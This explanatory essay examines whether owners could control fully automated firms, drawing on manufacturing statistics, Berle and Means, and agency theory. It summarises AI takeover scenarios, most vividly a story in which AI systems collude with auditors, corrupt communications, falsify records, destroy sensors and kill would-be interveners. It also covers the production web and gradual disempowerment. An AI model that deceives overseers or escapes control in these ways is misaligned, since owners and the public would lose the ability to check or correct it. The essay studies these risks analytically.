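# Economic output without human activity, and human control of automated firms

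## What it means for output to come apart from human activity

Economic output separates from human activity when production grows without matching growth in the work people do, their understanding of production, or the decisions they make about it. Machinery has let production grow faster than human work since the industrial revolution. AI systems and robots that could do every job, including management, might let it grow without matching growth in any of the three. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether people could then still direct what the economy makes.

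Suppose a group of factories employs 400 people and makes a million electric motors a year. AI systems take over design, then purchasing and scheduling, then management of the whole group, while robots work on the production lines and build more plants. Some years later, the group makes a billion motors a year and still has 400 people on its payroll. Its owner receives quarterly accounts and can inspect the motors, but she cannot say why the group bought a copper mine, or why it closed eleven plants and opened thirty. A full explanation would take her years to read.

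This would be an automated firm, meaning one in which AI systems and machines do nearly all the work, including management, whoever owns it. Nothing on that scale exists in 2026. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) expects full automation to transform the economy, but even it likens an AI model running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand. Most claims about automated firms are therefore about what would follow if machines could do all this work.

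### Three kinds of decoupling

Output decouples from human labour when it grows but the hours people work do not. It decouples from human understanding when firms do more and more that nobody with a say in the matter can follow. Control is the ability to change what a firm does in the way one wants, including by stopping it, and output decouples from human control when it grows beyond the reach of that ability. The motor group's output has clearly decoupled from labour and understanding. Whether it has also decoupled from control depends on what happens when the owner tells the group to sell the mine.

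Each of the three can occur without the others. A handful of people can run a hydroelectric station that lights a city, and they know how it works and can close the gates. A schoolteacher whose pension fund holds shares in four thousand companies has almost no contact, as an owner, with production and could not describe what most of them make, yet they would soon halt if their workers and managers stayed at home. A small shareholder may read every report a company issues and understand it better than some of its directors, but have no means of changing its policy.

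Anyone who argues from one kind to another ("people will no longer do the work, so they will no longer be in charge") therefore needs to justify that step. It also matters whose understanding and whose control is meant, since an owner may still control a firm after the public has lost control of it.

### American manufacturing since 1979

Output has been decoupling from labour for decades. American factories make about twice as much as they did in 1979 with about 35 percent fewer people. Manufacturing employment in the United States peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the latest figure in its *All Employees, Manufacturing* (2026) is 12.65 million, for September 2026. Over nearly the same period, the index of manufacturing output in the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production* (2026), which sets 2017 at 100, rose from 47.3 to 97.3.

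The path between those endpoints was uneven. The table compares the output index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Manufacturing Sector* (2026) with the bureau's employment index, which uses the same base. The last column is the ratio of the two.

| Quarter | Output (2017 = 100) | Employment (2017 = 100) | Output per worker (early 1987 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, first | 61.3 | 140.4 | 100 |
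| 2000, first | 96.4 | 138.6 | 159 |
| 2007, first | 103.4 | 112.9 | 210 |
| 2010, first | 91.3 | 92.7 | 226 |
| 2025, fourth | 98.5 | 101.6 | 222 |

Between 1987 and 2000, output rose by 57 percent and employment hardly changed, which is the closest historical parallel to the motor group. The large job losses came between 2000 and 2010, when employment fell by a third and output fell slightly. Since then, output has stopped growing faster than employment. *US Manufacturing Employment Growing Faster Than Output*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that employment grew by 9.4 percent between 2010 and 2025, while real output grew by only 5.1 percent. On the Federal Reserve's measure, output in 2025 was still about 8 percent below its 2007 peak.

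These figures are a poor guide to full automation. The employment series counts only people on manufacturers' payrolls, so it leaves out the hauliers, temporary staff and software contractors whom other firms employ. More than twelve million people still work in the sector, and people still run it. Output also grew far more slowly than the motor group's. The Federal Reserve's index took from 1979 to 2004 to double once, while the motor group's thousandfold increase requires ten doublings.

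### Quantity and money value

The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services it produces in a given period. Statisticians measure growth with real GDP, which many people read as output in dollars, adjusted for inflation. The essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* calls that reading extremely misleading. Real GDP growth is closer to an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by that good's share of total spending. When a good becomes so cheap that it makes up little of total spending, growth in its quantity adds little to real GDP growth.

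Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on care, teaching and other services that humans still perform. If the quantity of goods doubles in a year and the quantity of services stays the same, real GDP grows by about 50 percent. If goods then become so cheap that they take only a twentieth of spending, the same doubling adds about 5 percent. The motor group could see a similar effect in its own revenue, which would halve if it sold a thousand times as many motors at one two-thousandth of the old price.

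Binder forecasts physical output, the quantity of goods, machines, materials and energy, and does not convert it into GDP, because once machines make everything, including more machines, prices fall so far that the conversion no longer has a sound basis. He adds that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it sells for. This seems right for weapons and power stations, but it is less clear for human welfare. GDP weights each good by what buyers will pay for a little more of it, and the billionth motor may be worth very little to anyone. Physical output is also hard to measure, because tonnes of steel and numbers of robots cannot be combined into a single figure without some kind of weights, unless all the quantities grow at the same rate.

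American manufacturing already shows a milder version of the gap between quantity and value. The sector has doubled its output since 1979, but the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing* puts it at only 9.7 percent of American value added in the second quarter of 2026. AI is a more extreme case. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on computing for AI grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while the computing capacity behind it grew by over 200 percent a year and AI output, adjusted for quality, by over 2,000 percent a year. The output estimate depends heavily on the quality adjustment, which uses the falling price of a fixed level of performance and the pace of improvement in algorithms, so another method could give a very different number. Capacity also grew faster than spending, and that estimate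 depends less on such judgements.

### Ownership without control

Earlier company owners were in a position similar to that of the motor group's owner. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the typical large American company no longer answered to its owners. They wrote that an investor who puts money into such a company gives up so much to those who control it that he may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital".

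The evidence came from a study Means had published the year before, *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). Means distinguished ownership, control and management, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. Ownership is having an interest in an enterprise, control is having power over it, and management is acting on its behalf. If a child inherits a business, the child owns it but the child's guardian controls it. For companies, Means held that whoever can actually choose the board of directors has control.

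By that test, shareholders often had no control. The largest stockholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad at the end of 1929 owned 0.34 percent of its stock, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7 percent. A shareholder that small could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy, a form that handed the vote to a committee. Because the existing management picked the committee that elected the directors, it in effect chose its own successors. Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance and found that managements controlled 44 percent of them, and that these companies held 58 percent of the group's wealth. Owners of at least half the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies. He admitted that many of the classifications were careful guesses. Later historians have disputed how common the pattern was, though Cheffins and Bank, two law professors who surveyed that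 literature, still treat the separation of ownership from control as a sound reference point for American companies.

Such owners face what is now called the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who knows more than you to act in your interest. A driver who takes her car to a garage faces a small version of it. She cannot watch the mechanic all day, and even if she did, she could not tell a necessary repair from a needless one. Partial remedies include second opinions, audits, pay that depends on results, legal duties and the threat of dismissal. Shareholders can also sell their shares. Dissent's *The Corporation in America*, summarising Berle and Means, describes this as their only real power and a very imperfect check on managers.

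Shareholders can remove a company's chairman, but doing so can be expensive and difficult. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 percent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana when he fought to remove its chairman, Colonel Stewart, at the annual election of early 1929. Stewart had refused his request to resign and denied him control of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers and won with 59 percent of the votes outstanding. He could do this without understanding refining better than Stewart did, but he needed a large holding, a famous name and an election whose result the company would obey. Means doubted that a man with less prestige could have won with the same stake.

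In all these cases control passed from some people to other people. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad lived under the same laws as its shareholders and could go to prison for fraud. In an automated firm the agent would be an AI system. It might know far more than any human manager, and bonuses or the threat of prison might not influence it. But its designers could try to align it, meaning to build it so that it tries to do what the person or body it acts for wants, which no board has ever been able to do with a chief executive.

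### How people steer an economy

Many people besides shareholders and managers influence a company. Means remarked that every worker "from president to office boy" has a degree of control over the enterprise, and he added the government, customers, suppliers and above all the bankers who lend to it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, divide such influence into two kinds. People exert explicit influence when they strike, boycott, buy according to their values, refuse to work in industries they dislike, donate to causes and vote for regulation. They exert implicit influence without intending to, because an economy that runs on human work and spending has to serve people to some extent in order to function. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee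 because she has money, which she has mainly because someone needs her work.

Full automation would remove the influence that people have over firms as workers. They could not use a strike to pressure a firm that did not need their labor, and an industry with a bad reputation could staff itself with competent AI systems as easily as any other. An automated firm, by definition, also has no human managers, who now turn an owner's wishes into instructions and sometimes refuse to carry them out.

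Consumers would still have the right to buy or not to buy, but their influence would depend on where their money comes from. Most households live on wages, and if wages disappeared, their spending would have to come from dividends, public payments or savings. Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which people grow richer in absolute terms while their share of all spending shrinks, so that markets respond to them less and less. A consumer boycott would also have little effect on a firm that sells mostly to other automated firms, as a maker of industrial motors might.

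Owners would keep their legal right to the profits and to appoint whoever or whatever runs the firm. With the workers and managers gone, they would be almost the only people left in it. Voters and regulators would also keep their formal powers to tax, license, inspect and close plants, but those powers might not remain effective. Governments have so far needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped sustain political accountability. He points to rulers who can ignore their people because their income comes from oil, and warns that full automation could put every state in that position.

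Views on this prospect fall roughly into three camps. Kulveit and colleagues expect humans to lose control through many small steps rather than a sudden seizure of power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. A second camp holds that owners can direct firms they do not understand, much as Rockefeller directed an oil company, by judging results and replacing whatever runs the firm when the results are bad. A third camp expects some work to remain hard to automate for a long time, which would keep people as the bottleneck and therefore in charge. In a worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines can do the cognitive work after about 12 years but the physical work only after about 92.

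## The view that automated firms slip out of human control

People who expect automated firms to slip out of human control often make their case with a story about the future. The story starts close to the present and follows what happens as each company and government does what seems sensible at the time. Because the story spells out each step, critics can point to the one they think would not happen. Stories can also mislead, since a long series of believable steps may be unlikely as a whole.

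Three such stories and one longer argument, all dating from 2021 to 2025, cover the main ways people might lose control. They differ most in how badly the AI systems behave. In one, the systems end up falsifying everything people see, while in another they do what their owners ask and most people still lose their influence.

### Good reports and failing sensors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that machine learning would make people better at getting what they can measure, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues cite his argument as one forerunner of their own. A scenario published online in 2021 develops a similar idea for a whole economy.

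It begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and building sites, and design new factories and the robots that work in them. Other AI systems decide where to invest, relying on audits that machines also produce. Investors cannot tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see solar farms going up and want a share. The American government presses on because it fears that falling even a few years behind China would make it irrelevant. At this stage, people still understand most of what is happening.

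People then lose the ability to judge the work of automated firms. An engineer looking at the plans for a new factory cannot say why one robot design is better than another, or how much robustness the plans give up to save money. An investor cannot assess a proposal that depends on strange predictions about the next six months. So people oversee a firm by its measured results, without following how it reached them. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and American cities survive in simulated wars.

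The early failures of this method are easy to detect. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter based on revenue it never earned. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the communications so that all seems well.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise an AI system when they later discover a fraud, train it on the corrected figures, and check communications against satellite images. The systems learn to aim for results that will still look good next year. People then add auditors to check the auditors, cameras in the auditors' offices, and a hundred more cameras in case somebody tampers with one. These fixes work, so people keep relying on the method.

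Meanwhile, more and more of the economy has little to do with any human purpose. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and new industrial regions grow up where few people lived before. Human chief executives decide little except how to delegate to AI systems, and they can talk as if they understood their companies because AI assistants supply their talking points. The owner of the motor group would likewise rely on the group itself for an answer if a friend asked her about the copper mine.

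People could still shut the factories down at this point and let experts study them. But a country that did so alone would fall behind militarily, and its AI systems can forecast well how far. Most people also have little reason to want a shutdown, because they are healthier, better educated and living in better houses.

Warnings from AI watchdogs gradually stop helping. At first, the watchdogs can explain why a particular danger is real, and governments act on the warnings. Later, the explanations become too complicated for anyone to follow. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, while other auditors always report that there is none. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of machines whose purpose they cannot work out.

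The AI systems have learned to make sure that nobody ever reports trouble, which they can do by preventing trouble or by controlling the reports. People have spent years correcting the failures they could see, so only failures they cannot see remain. In the end, machines break into or destroy sensors, seize data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who might intervene. The reports and forecasts give no warning, because people would have prevented any plot that was going to show on camera. Experts who think about it are not surprised, but they had found no way to build better sensors.

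The scenario's author did not present it as the most likely future. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than the author expected. The author placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. A less competent society might break down much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft. The author guessed that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from slightly strange to transformed beyond recognition, and set the story near the fast end. A much slower version would be far less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

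The story also barely covers the alignment research that people and AI systems would be doing in those years. If that research produced systems that cared about the outcomes behind the reports, the ending would not follow. The earlier part, in which people stop understanding the economy and judge it by results, could happen either way.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which no single person, company or AI system causes the disaster. ("Multipolar" means that many powerful AI systems exist, under different owners.) Software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages begins to recommend more profitable decisions to managers. They find that it can also direct their staff and settle some conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry,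 and companies that hold back fall behind. It replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

The companies closest to full automation can negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, property companies, builders, utilities and a new kind of manufacturer that can make almost anything if it has materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together they can keep producing with no input from anyone else. Critch calls this group the production web. One company develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

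*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with more detail on how companies become fully automated. None of them plans to. Each improves one department at a time, starting with software that suggests prices and handles purchasing, and shareholders revolt when quarterly returns lag behind those of fully automated competitors. An automated steelmaker finds it easiest to buy iron ore from a supplier that can deal at the same speed.

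At first, the web supplies people outside it with cheap and plentiful goods. Meanwhile, oversight weakens. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without the payment records they need for an audit. Even the boards of the fully automated companies cannot tell whether the companies are, in Critch's words, "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts offer little help because, under American competition law, they look mainly for harm to consumers, and these companies sell consumers good products at low prices.

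Eventually, everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing goals at odds with human survival. By then, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and their sites are too widespread and well defended for anyone to stop the companies. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

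Critch then varies the story. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate instead of dropping out, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries follow them or lose importance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they can't do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

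Critch compares the production web to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Competition to produce similarly keeps companies moving in the same direction. A company that slows down to keep people involved loses business to one that does not, so closing one company or improving one AI system would change little. Critch wants AI systems with strong preferences against sidelining people, but he also wants less competitive pressure and more ways for companies to cooperate.

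The variations make his idea clearer, but they are weak evidence for it, since the same writer chose the ending each time. The story also covers the companies' goals only briefly. It loosely describes each company as maximising production, and says its real objectives are large, opaque sets of numbers tuned to reproduce productive business habits. Critics have objected that a company run this way is simply misaligned with its shareholders. An AI chief executive that tried to do what shareholders wanted could warn the board and would have no reason to let their water run out.

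*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, revises the story. In this version, the companies learn their goals by imitating human business leaders, and end up with a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. Life improves in almost every country as jobs disappear. The web of companies then starts to do more harm than good, but the characters can hardly perceive the turning point. The change is so gradual that people struggle to act together, and eventually they cannot reverse it. Even in the best ending, a successful shutdown brings decades of economic disruption, hardship and possibly famine.

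Critch and Russell cite the oil industry, which has interfered with its regulators in many countries, as an example of people building something and then failing to stop it. They also describe ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. The stock market "flash crash" of 2010 is closer to their subject. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars within minutes, though no one in particular was responsible. People repaired the damage afterwards. The oil industry still depends on human workers and customers, so its survival partly reflects what many people want. None of these cases shows an industry that kept running after people stopped working in it or buying from it.

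In a 2024 statement that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI and dies out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal estimate. The production web stories describe how this could happen, but they provide no way to calculate how likely it is.

### Machines that do as they are told

A fictional history of 2025 to 2040, published in 2025, removes much of the disagreement over goals. Its author chose concrete guesses over general trends. In the story, researchers know by 2027 how to train an AI system to accept changes to its goals. The means to control AI systems' goals arrive in time, and the systems largely obey.

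By the late 2020s, office work in rich countries consists mainly of supervising AI systems. Within a few hours, an employee might attend a team meeting, check on the systems, see her manager and approve the decisions that a law or contract requires a person to approve. Few companies lay off many people, because they are already profitable and have trouble working out which employees still hold essential knowledge. Instead, they stop hiring, even to replace people who retire.

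Laws preserve some of these jobs. Some American Democrats want to require human involvement in many company and government functions. Opponents object that people would merely approve the machines' output and collect a salary. Supporters reply that this is the purpose, since it would give people an income without upsetting society. The European Union passes a milder version in 2028. In the early 2030s, the EU has large hierarchies of jobs in which AI systems do all the work, while other AI systems check that companies obey the rules on human oversight. Managers privately admit that people aren't really overseeing anything. Their companies face competition from fully automated firms and from abroad, and many autonomous companies move to places with looser rules.

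In 2033, the United States tries to spread ownership instead. A new law stops robotics companies from selling most services directly to households and reserves that business for local licence holders. A man in Arizona can take out a government loan, buy ten plumbing robots and hire them out to his neighbours. AI systems handle the planning and accounts, so he has almost nothing to do. Competition among such businesses would push profits to zero, so the well connected try to take control of local licensing to keep newcomers out. Only a small part of the population ends up owning anything that earns much.

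In the story, robots do the work of about 1 billion human workers in 2035, 3 billion in 2036, 15 billion in 2037, 90 billion in 2038, 600 billion in 2039 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. In the last of those years, robot labour doubles about every four months. According to the story, the comparison with human workers makes less sense over time, because the robots increasingly do work that no human ever did.

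By 2040, the value of the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times what it was in 2025. If prices fell over that period, physical output grew even more. Most of the output goes to rivalry between great powers and competition for status among the very rich. A growing share goes to AI systems' projects that have hardly any connection with human activity. In 2030, people still made the real strategic decisions in companies and governments. Ten years later, AI systems do all the executive work, even where a person still holds the title, and people understand very little of what is happening.

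Automated firms can slip out of human control even if every machine obeys its owner, because the machines have different owners. If a thousand owners each had an AI system that followed instructions perfectly, some would tell it to reinvest everything, while others would ask for parks, long holidays or caution. The first group's firms would grow faster, so a few years later that group's instructions would direct more of the world's machines. After many rounds of this, the economy would mostly reflect whichever instructions produced the fastest growth. The owners who remained at the top would see their wealth rising and have no reason to intervene.

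This argument holds only if caution greatly slows a firm's growth. If an owner could spend a thousandth of her firm's output on parks and lose only a thousandth of its growth, she might keep her influence for a very long time. Some people in the story also have a great deal of power. When atrocities in Venezuela cause public outrage in 2036, the American president orders a change of government there, and it happens at once. China's leaders commit themselves to keeping at least a billion people at a decent standard of living. In both cases, political leaders decide something important and the machines carry it out. Ordinary people lose far more influence than their leaders do, but everyone loses control over the direction of the economy as a whole.

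### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar case in general terms. They extend their distinction between explicit and implicit influence from the economy to states and cultures, and expect both kinds to weaken as AI systems replace human work and thought. Existing bad incentives also become more dangerous, because a company that can already profit by misleading its customers would do so more effectively with AI systems than with human staff. Kulveit and colleagues define the end point, disempowerment, as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

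They name four incentives that would lead firms to hand over work and decisions:

- **Competitive pressure.** AI systems may come to make better and faster decisions about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would then be at a disadvantage.
- **Differences in scale.** A human expert needs years of training. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing it uses, run it all day and deploy it anywhere, so investors favour businesses that rely on such systems.
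- **Gaps in regulation.** Employers must observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, and workers pay income tax. AI systems carried few comparable costs when the authors wrote in early 2025.
- **Falling investment in people.** If a student expects machines to run factories in ten years, she may decide against training as a plant manager. Firms may stop offering the training for the same reason. Competent managers then become scarce, which makes automation more necessary.

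The last of these could cause trouble even if the technology falls short of expectations, since a country might lose its plant managers before machines could replace them. Governments could act most directly on the gaps in regulation, for example by taxing AI systems more and workers less. The authors suggest taxing revenue from AI, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more to gain from evading rules that cost them more. If only some countries adopt strict rules, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

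Wages might give little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Before the collapse, workers could reasonably conclude from years of rising pay that automation was good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In one, which they call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of all spending shrinks. If American consumer spending, now about 70 percent of GDP, grew tenfold while the whole economy grew a thousandfold, it would fall to 0.7 percent of GDP. Households would be better off than ever, but almost all economic activity would be things like building computing centres for calculations that no human could follow. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as an enormous loss even if nobody's life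 gets worse, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it had chosen.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the example above, a family whose income rose tenfold could not keep its home if rents rose a hundredfold. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains for food or medicine because serving machines paid better. Some things could remain very cheap, such as entertainment in virtual worlds or mood-lifting drugs. The authors compare people in the most extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

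The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger than the argument for absolute disempowerment, because it requires only that the economy grow much faster than human spending. For people to go hungry, they would also have to lose their property and public payments, or see both fall far behind the price of food and land. People own nearly all capital today, and if they kept it, they would receive the profits of the firms bidding against them.

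Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that owning capital would be enough, including that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. They also cite the writer Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not starve, so the example mainly supports relative disempowerment. People with no capital would depend on the state, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only moves the problem. A government that distributed the wealth from AI would have economic power over its citizens, who would have lost much of their economic power over it.

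### Misalignment, competition and the point of no return

The four accounts differ on what happens when the motor group's owner tells it to sell the copper mine. Late in the story about sensors, the records show a sale, but she cannot find out whether it happened. In the production web, the group sells while it still needs her goodwill and ignores the order once it does not. In the fictional history, it sells immediately. If the sale slows its growth, rivals that kept their mines overtake it, and her orders affect a shrinking share of the world's production. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, too, the group might follow her instructions exactly while the economy as a whole drifted away from what people want.

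| Account | Does it need misaligned AI? | Part played by competition | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing sensors (2021) | Yes | Deters any country from shutting down alone | When people can check machines only by asking other machines |
| Production web (2021 and 2023) | Partly, since firms copy business habits | Drives the whole process | When people depend on the firms for basic needs |
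| Fictional history (2025) | No | Favours the instructions that bring the fastest growth | No single moment, but probably past by 2040 |
| Gradual disempowerment (2025) | No | One of several incentives to hand over decisions | Unknown |

Better alignment would therefore help in only some of these cases. If engineers could make every AI system do what its owner wanted, the story about sensors would not end as it does and the production web would be much harder to explain, but the fictional history would hardly change. Competition matters in all four accounts, so evidence that firms can keep people in charge of decisions without losing business would weaken them all.

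The point of no return is hard to locate because life is still improving when people pass it. In the production web scenario, everyone becomes certain of the danger only after it is too late to act. Kulveit and colleagues leave it to future research to identify the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence. If they are right that the process is gradual, waiting for clear proof of harm would be a poor policy, because a shutdown becomes more disruptive the longer people depend on the firms.

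The same feature makes the view difficult to test. People would see rising incomes, cheap goods and clean audits if automated firms served them well, but they would also see them in the early years of these stories. The steps in between are easier to check, because researchers can already study whether competing firms remove people from decisions and whether people can catch mistakes in work they do not fully understand.

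## The view that owners can direct firms they do not understand

A patient who needs a new heart valve cannot follow the operation and is unconscious during it, but she still decides whether it goes ahead. The surgeon tells her the few facts she needs to choose, such as the risk of dying and what will happen if she does nothing, and then tries to do what she agreed to. An investor knows even less about the thousands of trades a fund manager makes with his savings, but he can say how much risk he will accept and when he wants his money back.

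Some researchers think the owner of an automated firm could be in much the same position. On this view, an owner has control if her agent acts for her and tells her anything that would change her mind. The owner of the motor group never has to learn why it bought a copper mine, as long as it would have warned her about anything she would have objected to and sells the mine when she says so. One reader who debated the point online with Kulveit and colleagues agreed that shareholders know little about what their companies do. But the reader argued that companies still serve shareholders' interests fairly well, so AI-run companies would probably return most of their surplus to their owners.

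The comparison with surgeons is weaker than it looks, because patients rely on other people to judge a surgeon, including examiners, colleagues in the operating theatre and expert witnesses in court. An automated firm might do things that no human expert could judge, and its owner would then have to ask other AI systems. The owner would depend on alignment much more than a patient depends on the surgeon's good character.

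### Agency costs with an AI manager

*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gives the standard account of what it costs to rely on an agent. It divides these agency costs into three parts. The first is the money the principal spends on watching and steering the agent. The second is the money the agent spends on reassuring the principal, for example by paying for an audit. The third, called the residual loss, is what the principal still loses because some of the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

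A founder who owns all of a company and spends $100,000 of its money on a luxurious office bears the whole cost. If she sells 80 percent of the shares and keeps running the company, the same office costs her only $20,000, so she has a reason to buy more luxuries. Investors who foresee this will pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling thought reduced effort probably mattered more than luxuries, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to search hard for new business.

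An aligned AI manager would remove much of this cost. It would not want a luxurious office or lose interest in finding new customers. It would have no career to protect, so it would have no reason of its own to hide poor quarterly results. Owners might prefer such a manager even if it were no more capable than a human one.

Other agency costs would remain, and the cost of checking the agent might grow. The owner would have to find out whether the system was aligned, and a badly aligned system might give the same reassuring answers as an aligned one. Her instructions would also leave things out. If she told the motor group to raise profits within the law, it might close a plant she would have kept open for the sake of the town. A good agent would ask her first, but a group that makes thousands of decisions a day can ask about only a few.

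Alignment also cannot settle disagreements among owners. One shareholder may want dividends, another may want growth, and a pension fund may own shares in the group's main competitor. A bad AI manager may also be harder to replace than a human one. A board that distrusts its chief executive can hire someone with different habits, but a second copy of the same AI system would probably make the same mistakes.

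### Christiano and Critch on the missing shareholders

Critch's production web story ends with automated companies using up the water and oxygen that people need. In a 2021 online discussion of the story, Christiano asked what had happened to the shareholders. He argued that a firm aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce about as efficiently as those firms. He accepted that competition would make firms produce and save a great deal. But he could not see why competition would determine what firms did with the proceeds, or why machines that were all aligned with the shareholders would stop benefiting them.

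Another participant thought Christiano was giving existing companies too much credit. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company whose shares she also holds, so a higher share price isn't always what shareholders want. But an owner with a well-aligned manager could tell it to take account of the town, which most small shareholders cannot do now.

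Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain the danger to the board. Critch answered that the board would already have given up the meetings where this could happen. At first, the AI chief executive checks in regularly, and the directors correct it when its choices drift from what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they accept that. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, and Critch gave competition law as one reason.

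Christiano replied that such a chief executive is already misaligned, just as someone who takes your property and returns it only if you check every day is not acting for you. Keeping the directors happy from day to day while moving further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Christiano's argument is stronger here, at least for a well-aligned system. Directors who drop routine meetings can still ask to be told about anything serious, and an agent that understood what they cared about would interrupt them if their survival were at stake. Critch's story requires a system that works well enough for the board to trust it but cannot tell when to warn them.

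Critch thought this realistically described what researchers would produce. He treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number very close to one up to exactly one. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), whereas rounding it to one first gives one.

The calculation applies to a chain of AI systems in which each one passes instructions to the next and loses a ten-thousandth of what the owner wanted. If errors never cancel out and nobody corrects them, 99 percent is left after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 10,000. If the owner fully restored her instructions after every 1,000 steps, at least about 90 percent would always be left. Small errors are therefore most dangerous in a firm that no longer checks its instructions with its owner.

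Critch accepted that his companies were misaligned in Christiano's sense, and said he should have made it clearer that the story was about failed bargaining. Christiano agreed in turn that alignment comes in degrees and that an aligned system would not automatically bargain well. He also expected many people to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that pleased the board and passed the best audits humans could understand, so commercial pressure might not make AI systems safe enough. This concession is serious because owners could then drift into the failing-sensors scenario without noticing.

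Christiano and Critch still disagreed about where an extra researcher would do the most good. Christiano favoured work on aligning AI systems with the people they act for. Critch expected technology companies to fund that heavily anyway, and wanted more people to study how companies and countries with powerful AI could reach agreements.

### What it costs to keep human goals

Christiano also drew on an argument by Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed forecasts about advanced AI. Shulman imagined two civilisations spreading through space. One wants to fill the places it reaches with happy people, while the other wants only to expand. The second seems bound to win, because it uses none of its resources to make people happy.

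Shulman argued that the first could expand almost as fast as its rival if it waited to create happy lives until its probes had reached the most distant galaxies they could. Until then, the probes would need to carry only some extra instructions, which might add a billionth to the data on board and slow the journey by a trillionth. By the time the rival's probes had travelled 10 billion light years, the first's would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

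If the resources within reach in space were endless, even this tiny handicap would eventually leave the slower side with almost nothing. Shulman answered that only a limited number of galaxies can be reached, because the universe is expanding. He also expected the instructions to survive copying, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about such races, agreed that the strategy could work but said it required a lot of foresight and self-control.

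An owner on Earth could do something similar by reinvesting now and spending later. Christiano estimated that if the average person saved 99 percent of their income and he saved 95 percent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, his share would fall by about 31 percent, or by 24 percent if the economy grew 1,000-fold.

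On the same assumption, an owner who spent half her income would become 33 times richer while the economy grew a thousandfold, so she would keep only about 3 percent of her original share. Shulman's strategy works well for owners who can put off spending most of their income, but it offers little to a family that needs most of its income to live on.

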